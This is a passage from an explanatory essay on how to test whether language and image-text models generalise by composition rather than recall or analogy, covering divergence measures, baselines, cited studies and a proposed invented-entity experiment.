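*D* = (1/*k*) Σ_*i* Σ_*f* *P*_test(*f* at *i*) · ln [ *P*_test(*f* at *i*) / *P*_train(*f* at *i*) ]

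For example, suppose only two functions can come first. In training, one comes first 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and the test reverses these shares. The divergence for that position is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln (1/9), or about 1.76. If training and test had the same shares, it would be 0.

Accuracy fell steadily as this divergence grew, even for models that wrote out each step. Skewing the positions also left fewer distinct sequences in training. Correcting for this made the effect smaller for string functions, but it was still significant. Equivalences made the fall steeper. They also allowed step-by-step models to reach correct final answers after incorrect intermediate steps, which never happened with the ciphers. A correct final answer is therefore not enough to show that a model followed the steps it wrote.

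Pruthi and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, on LiveCodeBench, where the task is to predict what a program will output. The benchmark contains several programs for the same problem, often written quite differently. For nine problems with six programs each, they added four of the six to the fine-tuning data and tested the model on the other two. Accuracy rose substantially for most of these problems, but very little when fine-tuning used only programs for other problems. The pattern held when they replaced the function names with random strings. The programs also differ in length and structure, so the researchers don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

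For entities and properties, the closest parallel is near-synonyms. A corpus may lack "counterfeit scarf" but contain "fake scarf", "knockoff scarf" and "imitation designer scarf". If text about those shows that the item is still a scarf, a model needs only the similarity in meaning between "counterfeit" and "fake" to reach the same conclusion about a counterfeit scarf. With five words for "counterfeit" and four for "scarf", the corpus search should cover all 20 combinations.

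Near-synonyms are equivalent only for some entities, though. A fake watch and a counterfeit watch are both watches, but a fake gun is usually a toy, while a counterfeit gun that imitates a famous brand may well fire. As with the string functions, one could measure how often two adjectives agree by asking people about many nouns with each adjective and counting how often the answers match. The string function results suggest setting a low threshold for agreement, because a model can exploit even partial agreement.

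### Baselines for guessing and similarity

A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how simpler strategies would score on the same items. A majority baseline always gives the most common answer, so it scores 80 percent if "yes" is right for 80 of 100 phrases. A stronger baseline gives the most common answer for each adjective, or combines the separate tendencies of the adjective and the noun. If a model doesn't beat that baseline, its score is no evidence that it used the particular combination.

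A frequency baseline picks whichever option looks more familiar. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), found that familiarity could be a serious problem for tests of CLIP models, which match images with captions. In one test, the model has to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped between objects. In the correct captions, 79.8 percent of the object-attribute pairs appeared in a standard set of image captions, compared with 41.8 percent in the swapped ones. Only 1.2 percent of the items had no familiar pairs. When the researchers kept only items where both captions were equally familiar, the ranking of the models changed.

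Another baseline is a model that detects which properties and shapes are present but not which belong together. Given an image of a red cube and a blue ball, it would accept "blue cube" as a match. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on artificial scenes went from near this baseline to nearly perfect on withheld objects as training covered a larger share of the possible objects. A test with a single hold-out size could therefore have suggested either that the models combine properties correctly or that they don't, depending on the size chosen.

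An analogy baseline, such as the program built by Ross and colleagues, answers using the known answers for similar phrases. It is most useful for choosing test items, because the phrases it gets wrong are the informative ones. The program got "tiny abundance" wrong, for example, because "tiny" hardly ever takes a thing out of its category. It also helps to estimate the best possible score. When Ross and colleagues redrew ratings from the human distributions, the new samples differed from the originals by 0.05 on average, so even a perfect model could not expect a divergence of zero.

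Researchers can also look for cases where the model has nothing to draw an analogy from. GPT-2 wrote the plural "LHAWs" in a text that mentioned an "LHAW", a string absent from its training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues attribute this plural to composition, since the model could hardly have learned which words "LHAW" resembles. They contrast it with "tearro" and "tornro", which GPT-2 produced from the Spanish word "torero" by treating its beginning as a form of "tear". Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the capitals alone make "LHAW" look like other abbreviations.

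### A test of one pairing

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can combine "homemade" with an entity it has only read about. They invent the plonet, a knitted ribbon that the harbour office issues and that entitles its wearer to gather seaweed. Is a homemade plonet still a plonet? Composition suggests that it isn't, because a ribbon someone knits at home gives no right to gather anything. Analogy with homemade scarves suggests that it is, and so does the usual effect of "homemade". The test could go as follows:

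1. Write down the answer that each route would give, then ask people who have read the same description. Jabbar and colleagues regard a test as badly posed if different routes lead to different answers, but composition and analogy can be separated only where they disagree. Human agreement provides an outside standard for which answer is right.
2. Choose a model with public training text, search that text for "plonet", and pick another name if it occurs.
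3. Invent a twin, the dovick, which is also a knitted ribbon but which the harbour shop sells to keep seaweed gatherers warm. A homemade dovick is still a dovick. Exchange the two names in half of the runs, so that their spelling can't explain the result.
4. Train the model on varied sentences about both. Include phrases like "a blue plonet", so that the position after an adjective is familiar, but leave out "homemade", "handmade", "forged", "fake" and similar words.
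5. Check that the model can say who issues plonets. Also train a second copy on text that states the answer about homemade ones, to make sure that the model can express it.
6. Repeat this with 50 pairs of twins, and count a pair as correct only if both answers are.

A model that always answered "yes" would get no pairs right, and neither would one that relied on analogy with things that look similar. Tossing a coin would get about 12 or 13 of the 50 pairs right, and 20 or more only 1.4 percent of the time. But the model might know that a homemade passport is not a passport and treat the plonet as another kind of permit. That analogy would rely on the feature that matters, and it is hard to rule out without searching for every comparable document.

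The designs differ in what they exclude:

| Design | Rival explanations it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase absent from a stand-in corpus | little with certainty, though recall becomes less likely | exposure elsewhere, paraphrase, translation, analogy |
| Phrase absent from the actual training text | recall of that wording | paraphrase, near-synonyms, analogy |
| Invented entity with a checked name | recall of facts about the entity | clues in the spelling, analogy, difficulty with strange words |
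| Pairing deleted before training | recall of the deleted sentences | sentences the filter missed, analogy, loss of other useful text |
| One combination withheld, its pattern kept | recall of that combination | swapping one word for a similar one |
| Whole pattern withheld | recall and simple swaps | failure because the training data allow several answers |
| No equivalent combinations in training | copying a result learned in another form | failure because of poor module coverage |
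| Twins with opposite answers | majority guessing and resemblance the twins share | analogy based on the feature that differs |
| Items that an analogy program gets wrong | that program's form of analogy | analogy with more examples or better similarities |
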